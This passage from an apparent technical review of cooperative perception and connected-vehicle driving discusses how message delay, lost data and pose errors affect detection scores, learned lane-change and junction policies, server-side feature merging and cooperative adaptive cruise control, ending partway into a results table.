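The table compares Sparse2comm with CoDynTrust, which had the best combined score among the earlier methods in the test. The scores are for DAIR-V2X at an overlap of 0.7, where the car's own lidar alone scored 30.8.

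| Disturbance | CoDynTrust | Sparse2comm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.8 |
| Lost data | 43.6 | 50.8 |
| 200 ms delay | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| Pose error | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| All three | 30.2 | 39.5 |

When all three disturbances acted together, every earlier method scored lower than the car using only its own sensors. This harsh test removed up to 90% of the features and added heading errors with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A 3-degree error shifts an object 50 m away by 2.6 m. On V2V4Real and OPV2V, some of the earlier methods still scored higher than the car alone under the same disturbances.

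Yang and colleagues also added each part of Sparse2comm separately to a simpler system that scored 27.8 in the combined test. Delay correction raised the score to 29.9, position correction to 33.3 and reconstructing missing features to 36.5. Delay correction helped least, although the relative gains would change with milder pose errors or longer delays.

Sending less data also shortens the delay. Yang and colleagues calculate that one full map takes 2.6 s to transmit over a 10 Mbit/s link, while Where2comm's selection takes 129 ms and Sparse2comm's patches take 26 ms. The Temporal Residual Bottleneck sends 1.01 MB, which would take about 0.8 s on that link, longer than any average delay in its tests. At 50 Mbit/s it would take 0.16 s.

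### How far to trust the scores

**Published scores are hard to reproduce.** When Yazgan and colleagues ran CoDynTrust on DAIR-V2X with an average delay of 300 ms, it scored 58.6 at the 0.7 threshold, compared with its published score of 64.3. Their own method scored 64.0, well above their result for CoDynTrust but slightly below the published one.

CoBEVFlow also scored lower than published, at 59.7 instead of 62.6. Part of the gap came from the released code, which sets all features outside the detected boxes to zero and so deletes background that the detector uses. Without this step, the score rose to 61.1. Switching off the movement of features as well left the score at 61.1, so moving features, CoBEVFlow's central idea, made no measurable difference in this test on real roadside recordings.

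Scores differ even more between papers. For TraF-Align on V2V4Real at 100 ms, Kong and colleagues report 39.99, and Li and colleagues report 50.80. The car-alone score on the same dataset is 22.47, 30.53 or 40.55, depending on the paper. One possible cause, according to Li and colleagues, is that some software ranks all the boxes in the dataset together while other software ranks them scene by scene, which gives different averages. Detectors and training also differ. A lead of two or three points is therefore meaningful only within one paper, where all the methods were scored the same way.

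**The delays are artificial.** In most of these tests, an old map arrives complete and with a correct age. On a busy radio channel, long delays and lost packets tend to occur together, but few of the tests combine them. Yazgan and colleagues do, but they describe their packet-loss test as a stress test rather than a model of a real channel. They also give the receiver the sender's current pose, which a real receiver would have to predict if the sender were moving.

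**SyncNet and CoBEVFlow treat timestamps from different vehicles as directly comparable**, as Han, Wang and Liwang (2026) point out in *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception*. In the earlier example, a 50 ms clock offset caused a 1.25 m error, which would be enough to fail the 0.7 threshold even with a perfect motion estimate. Han and colleagues use a message exchange based on the Precision Time Protocol to estimate the clock offset between vehicles, and they also estimate how fast it is changing. Their system then corrects the age of each map and gives less weight to features from a sender whose clock estimate is uncertain. In their simulations, this improved accuracy under clock drift.

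**Average precision doesn't measure driving safety.** A parked car on a side street counts as much as a stopped car in the ego vehicle's lane, and the 0.7 threshold can reject a box that is accurate enough for the planner. The vehicles in a recording follow the same paths whatever the network detects, so these tests can't show whether a network with a better score would prevent crashes.

The maps in these tests also cover short distances, reaching about 100 m ahead on DAIR-V2X and V2V4Real, and 140 m on OPV2V. The results therefore show how much shared features help with blocked views nearby, at distances a good lidar already covers when the road is clear. A car stopped 400 m ahead would be far outside all of these maps.

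## How does a learned driving policy weigh near and distant traffic?

A driving policy is the rule or network that turns the ego vehicle's merged picture of the road into an action. A learned policy is a neural network trained either by trial and error in a simulator or by imitating recorded drivers. On a busy road, the vehicle may have three cars within 50 m and reports on thirty more farther ahead. The policy needs a way to weigh both groups appropriately, because the near cars usually determine what is safe in the next second, while the far ones may determine which lane will be best in half a minute.

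### A lane-changing policy from 2020

Dong and colleagues stated this problem early and proposed a simple answer. Their policy's input has three parts: the ego vehicle's state, the vehicles its sensors detect, and the vehicles farther downstream that report by radio. A few numbers describe each vehicle, including how many lanes it is from the ego vehicle.

A neural network normally needs an input of fixed size, but the number of vehicles on the road keeps changing. The system therefore runs one small network, the encoder, on each vehicle separately, with the same parameters every time. It multiplies each output by a weight and adds the results together, so the sum has the same size for five vehicles as for fifty, and their order makes no difference. The weights are inversely proportional to distance and add up to 1:

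*w*ᵢ = (1/*d*ᵢ) / (1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*ₙ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to vehicle *i*. (The printed formula uses a symbol that the paper elsewhere defines as the lane offset. This must be a slip, because a car in the ego vehicle's own lane has an offset of zero, and the formula would divide by it.) For three vehicles at 50, 100 and 200 m, the weights are:

| Distance | 1/distance | Weight | Share in an unweighted sum |
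|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.020 | 57% | 33% |
| 100 m | 0.010 | 29% | 33% |
| 200 m | 0.005 | 14% | 33% |

A second network, the Q-network, takes the combined numbers and estimates a value for each of three actions: change left, keep the lane or change right. This value, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward that the car can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and chooses well from then on. After each step in the simulator, training moves the estimate towards

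*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions *a*′, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On the road, the car takes the action with the highest value. The reward favours speed and deducts for unsafe or needless manoeuvres. Because *Q* includes future rewards, the policy can accept the small cost of a lane change now to avoid a queue later, which is where the downstream reports come in.

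### What the distance weights change

Dong and colleagues warn that an unweighted sum lets distant traffic outweigh near traffic. With 3 vehicles nearby and 30 farther on, the near ones contribute only 3 of the 33 terms, or 9%. If one of the three brakes, the sum barely changes, and the Q-network has to distinguish that small change from the much larger variation in the other terms.

Weighting each vehicle by the inverse of its distance favors near traffic less than one might expect. If traffic is evenly spread, the stretch from 100 to 200 m ahead holds twice as many vehicles as the stretch from 50 to 100 m, but each gets half the weight on average, so the two stretches have the same total weight. Among vehicles 25 to 270 m ahead, those between 25 and 50 m get about 29% of the total weight, compared with 10% in an unweighted sum. Weighting by the inverse square of distance would raise their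 share to about 55%.

Distance is also a crude measure of importance. In the earlier example, a stopped car 400 m ahead is hidden behind a truck 60 m ahead. If these are the only two vehicles in range, the truck gets a weight of 87% and the stopped car 13%. Four more cars at 100 m would reduce the stopped car's weight to 4%, even if they were keeping pace with the ego vehicle and posed no danger. The encoder could compensate by producing unusually large numbers for a stopped vehicle, but it would have to learn to do so from training in which stopped vehicles mattered.

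Making the weights add up to 1 can hide how many cars are ahead. If nothing else is in range, a queue of ten stopped cars at 200 m gives the same combined numbers as a single stopped car.

### The results, and a range of 270 m

Dong and colleagues trained and tested the policy in a traffic simulator, where one self-driving car shared a four-lane, 500 m loop with 20 to 50 other vehicles. They compared the car's mean reward over ten test episodes with that of a rule-based driver.

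| Other vehicles | Learned policy | Rule-based driver |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1560 | 1570 |
| 40 | 1040 | 801 |

With 40 other vehicles, the learned policy scored 30% higher. With 20, it scored slightly lower, but a 10-point gap over ten episodes could easily be chance. This pattern makes sense because 20 vehicles spread over four lanes leave about 100 m between cars in each lane, so a driver who looks only at the nearest ones rarely gets stuck. With 40, the spacing is about 50 m, and choosing the wrong lane matters more.

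They also varied the connectivity range, using a 10% criterion to decide when extra range was no longer worthwhile, and found an "optimal" range of roughly 270 m. The threshold is a judgement, and a stricter one would probably have given a longer range. The best range also depends on traffic density. The group's shorter conference paper, *Spatio-weighted information fusion and DRL-based control for connected autonomous vehicles* (2020), describes finding an optimal range for each density.

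The 270 m range is not a sound design figure for real cars because it is more than half the length of the loop. A vehicle 270 m ahead of the ego vehicle is also 230 m behind it, so extending the range further mostly adds traffic that is closer from behind. The result might be quite different on a longer loop, or on a motorway where a queue can form 2 km ahead.

In the simulation, every vehicle sent reports, and they arrived instantly and without errors. On a real road, only some vehicles have radios, so the sum would leave out the rest of the downstream traffic. The policy also never has to handle data of different ages, the gap that Dong and colleagues had pointed out in earlier research. They leave both past observations and delay to future work. The results don't include crash rates. A higher total reward could come from faster driving, safer driving or both, so the 30% gain doesn't show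 whether the policy was safer.

### How to give a policy old data

Q-learning assumes that driving is a Markov decision process, in which the current situation and the chosen action are enough to predict what happens next. Late data break this assumption. Suppose the policy chooses an action every 0.1 s, using traffic data that are 0.3 s old. It has taken three actions since the data were recorded, and other drivers may have responded to them. The same data can lead to different outcomes depending on whether the car spent those 0.3 s braking or starting a lane change.

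The remedy is to put the missing actions into the state. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) credits it to Bertsekas in 1987 and to Altman and Nain in 1992. For a delay of Δ steps, the augmented state is

*x*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋Δ, *a*ₜ₋Δ, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

When observations are delayed, the state consists of the last situation observed and every action taken since. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this state contains all the available information about the delayed process, so the problem is a Markov decision process again and ordinary Q-learning applies. If the delay varies, the state also needs the age of the observation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) adds a count of the steps since new data last arrived.

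The drawback is that delay increases the number of possible states. In the formal version in *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026), each step of delay multiplies that number by the number of actions. With three actions, a delay of 3 steps multiplies it by 27, and a delay of 10 steps by 59,049. A neural network can learn from only some of these states, but it needs enough of them to act sensibly in the rest.

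Varying delays can also make reports arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) gives an example in which the observation from step 3 arrives at step 4, but the one from step 2 doesn't arrive until step 5. Under that paper's assumptions, the agent has to use observations in order, so it holds the newer one until the older one arrives. This simplifies the mathematics, but a car should use the newer position of a braking vehicle without waiting for an older one.

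Driving differs from the textbook case in two ways. First, the ego vehicle's own position and speed are current. Only the information about other vehicles is late, and its age differs by sender. Second, the theory assumes that the late observation was complete, but if no one has reported a hidden car, adding the past actions won't reveal it.

### Policies trained or tested with late messages

Most recent policies with published tests of delay learn to handle it by training the network on late data, which is more practical than building the full augmented state.

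*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that chooses lane changes, acceleration and braking. The policy receives the car's own current data and delayed data from its neighbours, but its state, as the paper defines it, includes neither the age of the delayed data nor the car's past actions. A separate safety shield checks every action against the neighbours' reported positions, using wider margins to allow for delay, and changes the action only as much as needed to keep the car within those margins.

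In simulation, with messages always two steps late, their results over 50 test episodes list the following:

| Policy | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2 | 125 |
| Trained with random noise in its observations | 10 | 95 |
| Earlier system with no delay in training | 15 | 76 |
| Full system without the safety shield | 42 | 29 |

The shield made the biggest difference. Training with delay seems to have helped too, although the earlier system may differ in other ways. Two collisions show that the shield's formal guarantee depends on its assumptions about the vehicles and the data.

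The return was higher with messages five steps late (162) than with messages one step late (120). Smith and colleagues say that a policy trained for one fixed delay can specialise in it, but this doesn't explain why the longer delay should be better. When the delay varied between zero and five steps, the return was 140, with no collisions. The collision counts are too small to show clearly that any of these delay settings is safer than another.

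They then ran the trained policies on one-tenth-scale cars. On a three-lane track with two obstacles, cars using one type of controller had one collision without radio messages and none with them. These cars also finished about 9% sooner when they used the messages. In the group's tests of communication, the shield intervened in 11.4% of cases with messages and 18.7% without. The measured radio delay was 10 to 20 ms, but the cars sent messages five times a second, so the data could be over 200 ms old just before the next message arrived.

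In *SIGN-MAPPO*, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that self-driving cars use to decide whether to stop or go at a junction without traffic lights. Each car keeps the latest valid record for every other vehicle and updates its decision ten times a second. The timestamp shows which record is newest, but the ten basic numbers that describe each vehicle to the network don't include the record's age.

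This policy uses attention to weigh other vehicles. The network scores each related vehicle based on what that vehicle and the ego vehicle are doing, then converts the scores to weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Distance is one of the inputs, but a vehicle farther away can get the highest weight if its path crosses the ego vehicle's. Only vehicles whose routes conflict or that follow one another in a lane count as related, so other traffic can't take weight away from a threat. The problem is much smaller than Dong and colleagues', however, because the cars make these decisions only in the last 55 m before the junction.

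In simulations with 90 vehicles, half of them self-driving, 97.5% of the vehicles got through within the time limit and 0.10% were in a collision, or about 4 of 4,050 vehicles over 45 test runs. The cars also tell each other whether they intend to go. Without this exchange, the collision rate rose to 1.22%.

Fan and colleagues then delayed the vehicle data by 30 to 180 ms, and separately dropped 10% to 50% of the messages. Collisions and completions hardly changed, but crossing times rose by roughly one to two standard deviations, apparently because the cars became more hesitant. At the target speed of 50 km/h, though, a car moves only 2.5 m in 180 ms. Sudden human behaviour was far more harmful. In dense traffic with mostly aggressive drivers and abrupt manoeuvres such as emergency braking, 8.4% of vehicles were in a collision.

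Some tests of delay are easier than they sound. *MARL-CC* (2025) simulates 20 cars with message delays averaging 50 ms and 5% packet loss, but the simulation advances in 100 ms steps, so a typical message arrives within a single step.

### Language models that share what they know

A language model can take reports as text, or as features converted into a form it can process, and reason about which ones matter. *LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes V2V-LLM, in which a central model reasons over features from several connected vehicles. The paper also notes that most such systems start only after the data have been collected, so they don't choose which vehicles should send data.

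*CoVLM-Bench* (2026), which uses real recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors, reports lower planning errors when a model first learns to answer questions about the scene. It also reports lower planning errors when the model's training includes written reasons for the driving decisions.

Response time is the main difficulty. In *SwarmDrive* (2026), vehicles run small language models on board and consult each other only when a model is uncertain. At one simulated junction with a blocked view, this raised the success rate from 68.9% to 94.1%. A decision took 151 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 4.5 m. A reference system in the cloud took 510 ms, during which the car travels 15 m. The 151 ms figure assumes a future 6G network, and the test covered no other type of road.

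*CoLMDriver* (2025) works around the delay by running two systems in parallel. Vehicles negotiate through language models about who should go first, while a faster planner keeps producing the detailed path. This suits the difference between near and distant traffic rather well, because a car can take half a second to decide to leave its lane for something 400 m ahead but can't wait that long to brake for the car in front.

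### Drivers that barely notice a delay

An end-to-end driver is a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path and is usually trained to imitate recorded drivers. Several now also take reports from other vehicles as input, and at first sight they seem to tolerate late reports very well.

OmniV2X (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes a camera image, a navigation command and up to 16 objects from a standard Sensor Data Sharing Message, and learns through attention which of these to use. On real recordings from DAIR-V2X-Seq, its planned positions over the next three seconds were wrong by 0.86 m on average, compared with 1.49 m for the previous best system, UniMM-V2X (Song, Xia and colleagues, 2026). OmniV2X also needs much less radio capacity. Sending 16 objects at 44 bytes each, twice a second, takes 1,408 bytes a second, while UniMM-V2X needs about 930,000.

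Peng and colleagues added 500 ms of delay to the messages, enough for a car at 10 m/s to be 5 m from its reported position. The average error was 0.853 m, practically the same as without the delay, even though the 13 numbers describing each object don't include its age, which the standard message supplies.

This is probably because the driving policy hardly depends on the messages. Giving it plenty of messages instead of none reduced the error by only 5.6% on average, and by 11.9% on a difficult subset. Most of OmniV2X's lead came from earlier training on a large collection of single-car drives. Without that training, its error was 1.56 m.

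The system in Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Defer to Plan* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It keeps the car's data and the roadside unit's data separate until the planning stage, where an attention mechanism weights each one. When the roadside data arrived 600 ms late, the average path error rose from 0.599 to 0.613 m. The group attributes this small increase to the network learning to rely more on the car's own data when the roadside data no longer line up. That may be right, but the error would also change little if the network had never relied much on the roadside data.

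These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations because they are open-loop, meaning they compare the planned path with the one a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car and changes what happens next. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces a closed-loop benchmark for driving policies that use roadside data, argues that open-loop measures miss the main benefit of reports, such as braking in time for a hidden pedestrian. Most of a recording contains no such event, so a policy that ignored every report could still score well on average.

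### Why imitation teaches so little about reports

Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, examined what caused the expert driver to brake in the training data for V2Xverse, a widely used driving simulation. The ego vehicle's own sensors could detect 97.7% of the 7,158 causes, and none of the causes was a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could detect. A network trained on these drives therefore has almost no examples of a report changing a decision. Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found, using their closed-loop benchmark *MDrive*, that sharing perception doesn't always improve planning.

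CoSel avoids the problem by giving the planner only the ego vehicle's own data, without reports from other vehicles. The planner proposes many possible paths and speeds and identifies its preferred option. A separate network takes detections from all sources, including the age of each one, and predicts where every road user might go. This network has plenty of training data, because its predictions can be checked against the later movement of every vehicle in every recording. To train it on hidden road users, the researchers deleted some of the ego vehicle's detections and left the reports in place.

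For each proposed plan, a fixed rule then estimates the probability that the ego vehicle can follow it without a collision:

*P* = product over all objects of [(1 − *e*) + *e q*]

*e* is the probability that the object exists, and *q* is the probability that the plan avoids it if it does. Suppose a roadside unit reports a car about to emerge from a side street, with *e* = 0.8, and the planner's preferred plan avoids only a quarter of the car's predicted paths. The car's factor is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the risk from it is 60%. A slower plan that avoids every predicted path has a factor of 1. If the preferred plan's total risk is above a set limit, CoSel chooses the most similar plan whose total risk is within the limit.

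This rule does not weight objects by distance. A distant object counts only if its predicted path meets the ego vehicle's, so thirty harmless cars downstream barely change the result. The rule also makes each intervention easy to explain, because engineers can look up which object raised the risk and which vehicle reported it.

On 85 simulated routes, the group compared driving scores, which combine the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and other violations:

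| System | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 57.6 |
| CoSel with the ego vehicle's own detections | 62.9 |
| CoSel with roadside detections as well | 70.7 |
| CoDriving, which feeds shared features to its planner | 59.1 |

About 40% of CoSel's improvement over the planner came from the safety check alone, and the rest came from the reports. Driving scores from different papers aren't comparable. For example, CoDriving's score of 77.15 comes from the *Defer to Plan* tests, which used 67 routes.

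A second test isolated the value of the reports by removing pedestrians from the ego vehicle's sensor data in 72 scenarios, so only the shared data could reveal them. Both cooperative systems received the missing information, but CoSel used it much better. Its collisions rose from 17 to 19, while CoDriving's rose from 19 to 32. The planner without reports collided in 50 scenarios.

CoSel, however, is built for hazards a few seconds away. The group reports prediction errors for up to 4 s ahead, when the average error reaches 2 m. At 30 m/s, a car travels 120 m in 4 s. If the safety check extends no farther than that, a car told of a stopped vehicle 400 m away would drive 280 m before changing its plan. The car would still need a policy that plans over a longer distance to make the gradual slowing or early lane change that Dong and colleagues had in mind.

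## How late can a report be before it makes driving less safe?

The ego vehicle keeps moving while a report is on its way, so every delay uses up road. The oldest report it can still act on safely has an age of roughly

*t* = *s* / *v*

where *v* is the ego vehicle's speed and *s* is the spare distance. That is the distance to the hazard when some other sensor first detects it, minus the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop. With 4 m to spare, a car at 14 m/s (50 km/h) can tolerate an age of 286 ms, and a car at 28 m/s can tolerate 143 ms.

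Landle and colleagues chose 4 m because it is about the width of a lane, and rounded the lower-speed limit to 300 ms. They didn't test the higher speed, and their 143 ms limit for it makes the generous assumption that the spare distance stays at 4 m. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 16 m from 14 m/s and 65 m from 28 m/s, so a sensor would have to detect the hazard 49 m farther away at the higher speed to leave the same 4 m.

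### Stationary hazards and moving ones

A report of the stopped car 400 m ahead can be much older. A gentle stop from 30 m/s takes 240 m, which leaves 160 m, or about 5 s of travel, so a report could be 5 s old and still allow a gentle stop. A report 10 s old could still allow a hard stop. Even if the stopped car pulls away at 2 m/s², it takes 2 s to move 4 m, and by then it is leaving the place where it was a danger.

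A moving car gives less warning than a stationary hazard because it can brake or turn across the ego vehicle's path within a second. Predicting the other car's current position corrects the map, but it can't recover the distance the ego vehicle covered before it learned of the hazard.

Published latency limits can understate how old a car's information gets. Zhang and colleagues list a maximum latency of 100 ms for forward collision warnings and a minimum rate of two messages a second. At that rate, the information can be 600 ms old just before the next message arrives. That would be fine for a report about a stationary car, but not about one that has just started braking on a motorway.

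In 303 episodes from the tests of CoSel, road users reported only by the roadside unit made the planner's preferred plan too risky. The ego vehicle's own detections confirmed the conflict within 6 s in 73% of these episodes, a median of 1.4 s after the report. A 300 ms delay would use up about a fifth of that lead. However, Li and colleagues assumed ideal communication, so they didn't measure how delay affects CoSel's driving.

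### How Conductor limits the age of its data

Conductor, the server software from Landle and colleagues, merges feature maps from a junction's roadside unit and connected cars. Merging takes longer with each additional car. When the server merged every available map, the 95th-percentile age rose from 292 ms with 17 cars to 302 ms with 19, just over the limit.

The extra cars often add little, because they detect the same objects as the roadside unit, which has a high viewpoint. In one set of measurements, the roadside unit alone found 54% of the objects. Adding 22 cars raised this to 60%, but merging took four times as long.

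Conductor therefore merges only the cars that add most to the roadside unit's data. Each sender transmits a confidence map along with its feature map. The confidence map gives each cell a number between 0 and 1 for how sure the sender's network is that the cell contains an object. For each car, the server calculates

score = sum over all cells of *c* × (1 − *r*)

where *c* is the car's confidence and *r* is the roadside unit's. If the car's confidence is 0.9 and the roadside unit's is 0.1, the cell adds 0.81 to the score. If both are 0.9, it adds only 0.09.

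The server also decides how many cars' data to merge. At a busy junction, the network, data packing and the wait for the planner take about 130 ms of the 300 ms, leaving 170 ms for computing. Conductor aims to finish computing within 130 ms to keep a margin. It estimates the computing time for merging data from 0, 2, 4, 8 or 12 cars and rules out any option that would take too long. It uses the remaining time to predict paths, starting with fast objects that are close to a connected car and may pass very near another vehicle.

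At one junction, other vehicles hid 45% of objects from the roadside unit. Choosing the right cars clearly helped the server find more of these hidden objects, and the table shows what share of them it found.

| Cars merged | Hidden objects found |
|---|---|
| Four at random | 28.3% |
| All | 34.9% |
| Four chosen by Conductor | 35.4% |
| Best four, chosen with the answers known | 36.5% |

The four cars Conductor chose did as well as all the cars together, because some cars mostly added noise. This junction was a favourable case. Across 16 junctions, Conductor typically closed about a third of the gap between a random choice and the best choice, and it did worse than random at two of them.

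### Driving tests with late data

Landle and colleagues then used a closed-loop simulation to test how a report's age affects driving. The ego vehicle turned left across the path of a car travelling at 13 m/s with a distracted driver. A run succeeded if the ego vehicle avoided a collision, didn't brake for a ghost object and kept to at least 60% of its target speed.

In one experiment, the planner received perfect detections late, which isolated the effect of delay. Nearly every run succeeded with delays up to 280 ms, about half succeeded near 320 ms, and none did above 380 ms. At 14 m/s, the self-driving car travels only 1.4 m in the 100 ms between nearly complete success and complete failure. The drop is probably this sharp because all the runs used much the same geometry. In real traffic the spare distance varies, so some manoeuvres would fail well below 300 ms and others would tolerate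 much longer delays.

The next tests used the full system, with real detection errors and computing times. A row of parked vehicles hid the crossing car from the ego vehicle, and either 4 or 12 connected cars waited at the junction and sent data to the server. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| What the server merged | 4 connected cars | 12 connected cars |
|---|---|---|
| Object lists | 0.40 | 0.40 |
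| All feature maps | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Feature maps chosen by Conductor | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With four connected cars, merging all the feature maps worked every time. With twelve, it did worse than the object lists, because the server took so long to merge the maps that the data were about 350 ms old when the planner used them. The additional cars were standing in a queue and posed no danger themselves, and their data made driving less safe only by causing this delay. Conductor kept the age of the data between 120 and 150 ms.

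Late data caused failures even when the ego vehicle had a clear view of the crossing car. With twelve connected cars and all maps merged, only 2 of 10 such runs succeeded. The planner was apparently relying on the server's old data even though the car's own sensors could detect the danger. The simulation platform described in *eCAV* (Landle, Amarnath and colleagues, 2025) lets a car override stale server data with its own sensor data. That option might have prevented many of these failures.

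The pattern was the same under heavy load in two other manoeuvres with a hidden car: driving straight across a junction, and overtaking a slower car that hid an oncoming one. Conductor succeeded in 9 of 10 runs of each manoeuvre, while merging everything succeeded in 1 of 10. Object lists succeeded in 3 of 10 crossings and 4 of 10 overtakes.

### How solid is the 300 ms result?

Each success rate comes from only ten simulated runs. The difference between 9 and 1 successes is very unlikely to be chance, but 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The difference between 4 and 1 could easily be chance in a single manoeuvre, but it is more convincing because all three manoeuvres showed a similar difference.

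The comparison with object lists is also uneven because the lists came from YOLOv5, which detects objects in camera images, while the feature maps came from lidar. Landle and colleagues blame the failures on late fusion itself, but a better detector might have found the partly hidden car. A fairer test would use the same lidar detector for both.

It is also odd that twelve cars overloaded the server, because the limit was between 17 and 19 cars in the offline tests, which replayed recorded scans without driving. Interpolating between the offline results gives an age of roughly 235 ms for twelve cars, about 110 ms less than in the driving tests. Landle and colleagues don't explain the difference.

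The paper's description of the system suggests that a queue at the server is a possible cause. If processing one set of maps takes longer than the 100 ms between merges, the next set may have to wait, and a test that times each update separately wouldn't include that wait. The driving tests also simulated the network live, which could have added delay, but Conductor's data arrived in 150 ms or less on the same network, so a queue seems more likely. If so, a real server could reach its limit with far fewer than 17 cars. This wouldn't change the link between age and failure, because the test with perfect detections showed it separately.

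Real radio links may be slower than the simulated one. According to *Fresh, Not Full* (2026), feature maps sent over a real V2X link between three vehicles and a roadside unit in the CooperScene benchmark arrived eight frames late. At the usual ten frames a second, that is 0.8 s, well over twice Conductor's limit. *CooperDrive* (2026) tested a system on the road in which vehicles share their detections, and the whole process from sensing to planning took 89 ms on average. That is within even the 143 ms limit, although the slowest messages could have taken much longer than the average.

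### Cooperative cruise control

Researchers have studied late messages for much longer in car following. Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car in front, usually by radar, and adjusts speed to keep a set gap. Cooperative adaptive cruise control also uses the acceleration that the car in front sends by radio, so the following car can start braking almost as soon as the car in front does, before the gap has visibly shrunk. According to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*, the radioed acceleration may account for about 80% of the control action.

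This makes short gaps possible, but a line of cars can amplify small disturbances. Suppose the first car slows by 2 m/s and each car behind it slows 5% more than the one in front. The tenth follower then slows by 3.3 m/s and the twentieth by 5.3 m/s. A line of cars is **string stable** if disturbances don't grow as they pass backward. In mathematical terms, if the speed of car *i* swings by an amount *A*ᵢ, then

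*A*ᵢ ≤ *A*ᵢ₋₁

for fast and slow swings alike.

*A Review on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) Systems* (2018) concludes that cars responding only to the car directly in front can't be string stable if they keep a fixed distance. They can be if the distance grows with speed so that the time gap stays constant.

Radio delay raises the shortest time gap that is string stable. A simple controller shows by how much. For each metre of error in the gap, it changes the acceleration by *p*, and for each metre per second at which that error is changing, by *k*. It adds the radioed acceleration and smooths the total over a period equal to the time gap. If the car carries out every command at once and the radio delay is *θ*, the shortest string-stable time gap is approximately

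*h* = √(2*θ* / *k*)

Without radio messages, it is

*h* = √(2 / *p*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.7, the results are:

| Radio delay | Shortest time gap | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.24 s | 7 m |
| 150 ms | 0.65 s | 20 m |
| 300 ms | 0.93 s | 28 m |
| No messages | 3.2 s | 95 m |

A controller that responds more strongly to gap errors can use a shorter gap when there are no messages. With *p* = 1, the minimum gap falls to 1.4 s, but the ride gets rougher. Lag in real engines and brakes raises the minimum.

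Experiments support the theory. A Dutch team fitted six passenger cars with cooperative cruise control designed to allow time gaps well below one second, and the test results closely matched the calculations. Qin and Orosz (2020), in *Experimental Validation of String Stability for Connected Vehicles Subject to Information Delay*, found a similar match using small ground robots and showed that a suitable controller can keep a line of vehicles string stable despite the delay. Unreliable communication was one of the main problems at a 2011 competition in which nine vehicles from different European institutions had to drive together.

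String stability doesn't rule out a collision. Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* that a following car also mustn't overshoot when it adjusts its speed. Differences in braking ability matter too. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 20 m apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car starts braking 150 ms later and can brake at 6 m/s² at most. It needs 23 m more road to stop than the front car, which is more than the 20 m gap, so the cars collide.

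### When the messages stop

If the messages stop, the following car still has its radar, but it is suddenly too close to the car in front. In the table, the string-stable gap grows from 20 m with a 150 ms delay to 95 m with no messages. A car driving 3 m/s slower than the car in front needs 25 s to open up the extra 75 m. In the braking example, a car that relied on radar and started braking 0.5 s late would need 34 m instead of 23 m.

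The car can fall back on ordinary adaptive cruise control and widen the gap. A gentler option is an intermediate mode, in which the car uses its own sensor data to estimate the acceleration of the car in front until the gap is wide enough.

Böhm and colleagues use a controller that adjusts the following gap before the radio connection fails completely. It receives speeds from vehicles farther ahead, which lets the car follow more closely than its own response time would otherwise allow. The controller adds the current radio delay to that response time. As the delay grows, it first changes how much weight it gives each vehicle's speed, then widens the time gap when that is no longer enough. They tested this in simulation and with small-scale vehicles. A real car would also need to tell lasting increases in delay from brief ones so that it didn't keep changing its gap, which they leave to future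 work.

Vehicles can also make late messages more useful by sending their plans. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (Gupta, Ard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a real car that followed a simulated one, using messages sent through a roadside unit and real V2X radios. The researchers first flooded the roadside unit with junk traffic to measure the resulting delays, then reproduced delays of up to two seconds in the driving tests.

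In one version, the simulated car sent only its current position, speed and acceleration, and the real car's controller assumed that the acceleration would continue. The real car often collided with the simulated car when messages were late. In another version, the simulated car also sent the positions, speeds and accelerations it planned for the next few seconds. The cars never collided in the runs that used these plans.

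A late plan is still useful because the following car can skip the part that has already passed. If the plan has one entry every 0.1 s and arrives 0.6 s late, the controller starts at the entry for 0.6 s. If the delay is longer than the plan, the controller cautiously treats the car in front as stopped at the plan's last position. But this works only while the car in front keeps to its plan. If its driver brakes for a child, the old plan is wrong, and the following car has to rely on its own sensors until a new message arrives.

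*CADET* (2026) simulated one vehicle following another and compared two ways of using the network to prevent a collision. The first sent sensor data to a large detection model in the cloud, and the following vehicle braked according to the results. It stopped in time with typical network delays but collided at the 90th and 99th percentiles of delay, even though the larger models detected objects more accurately. The second used direct messages about what the vehicle in front intended to do, and it prevented a collision at every delay tested.

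### Other driving tests with delay and lost messages

The closed-loop tests in *Select2Drive* (2025) show a more gradual decline than Conductor's. *Select2Drive* compared several ways of sharing feature maps on 31 simulated town routes. The table gives the driving scores (higher is better). A car with the same type of planner but no shared data scored 38.5.

| Method | No delay | 100 ms | 200 ms |
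|---|---|---|---|
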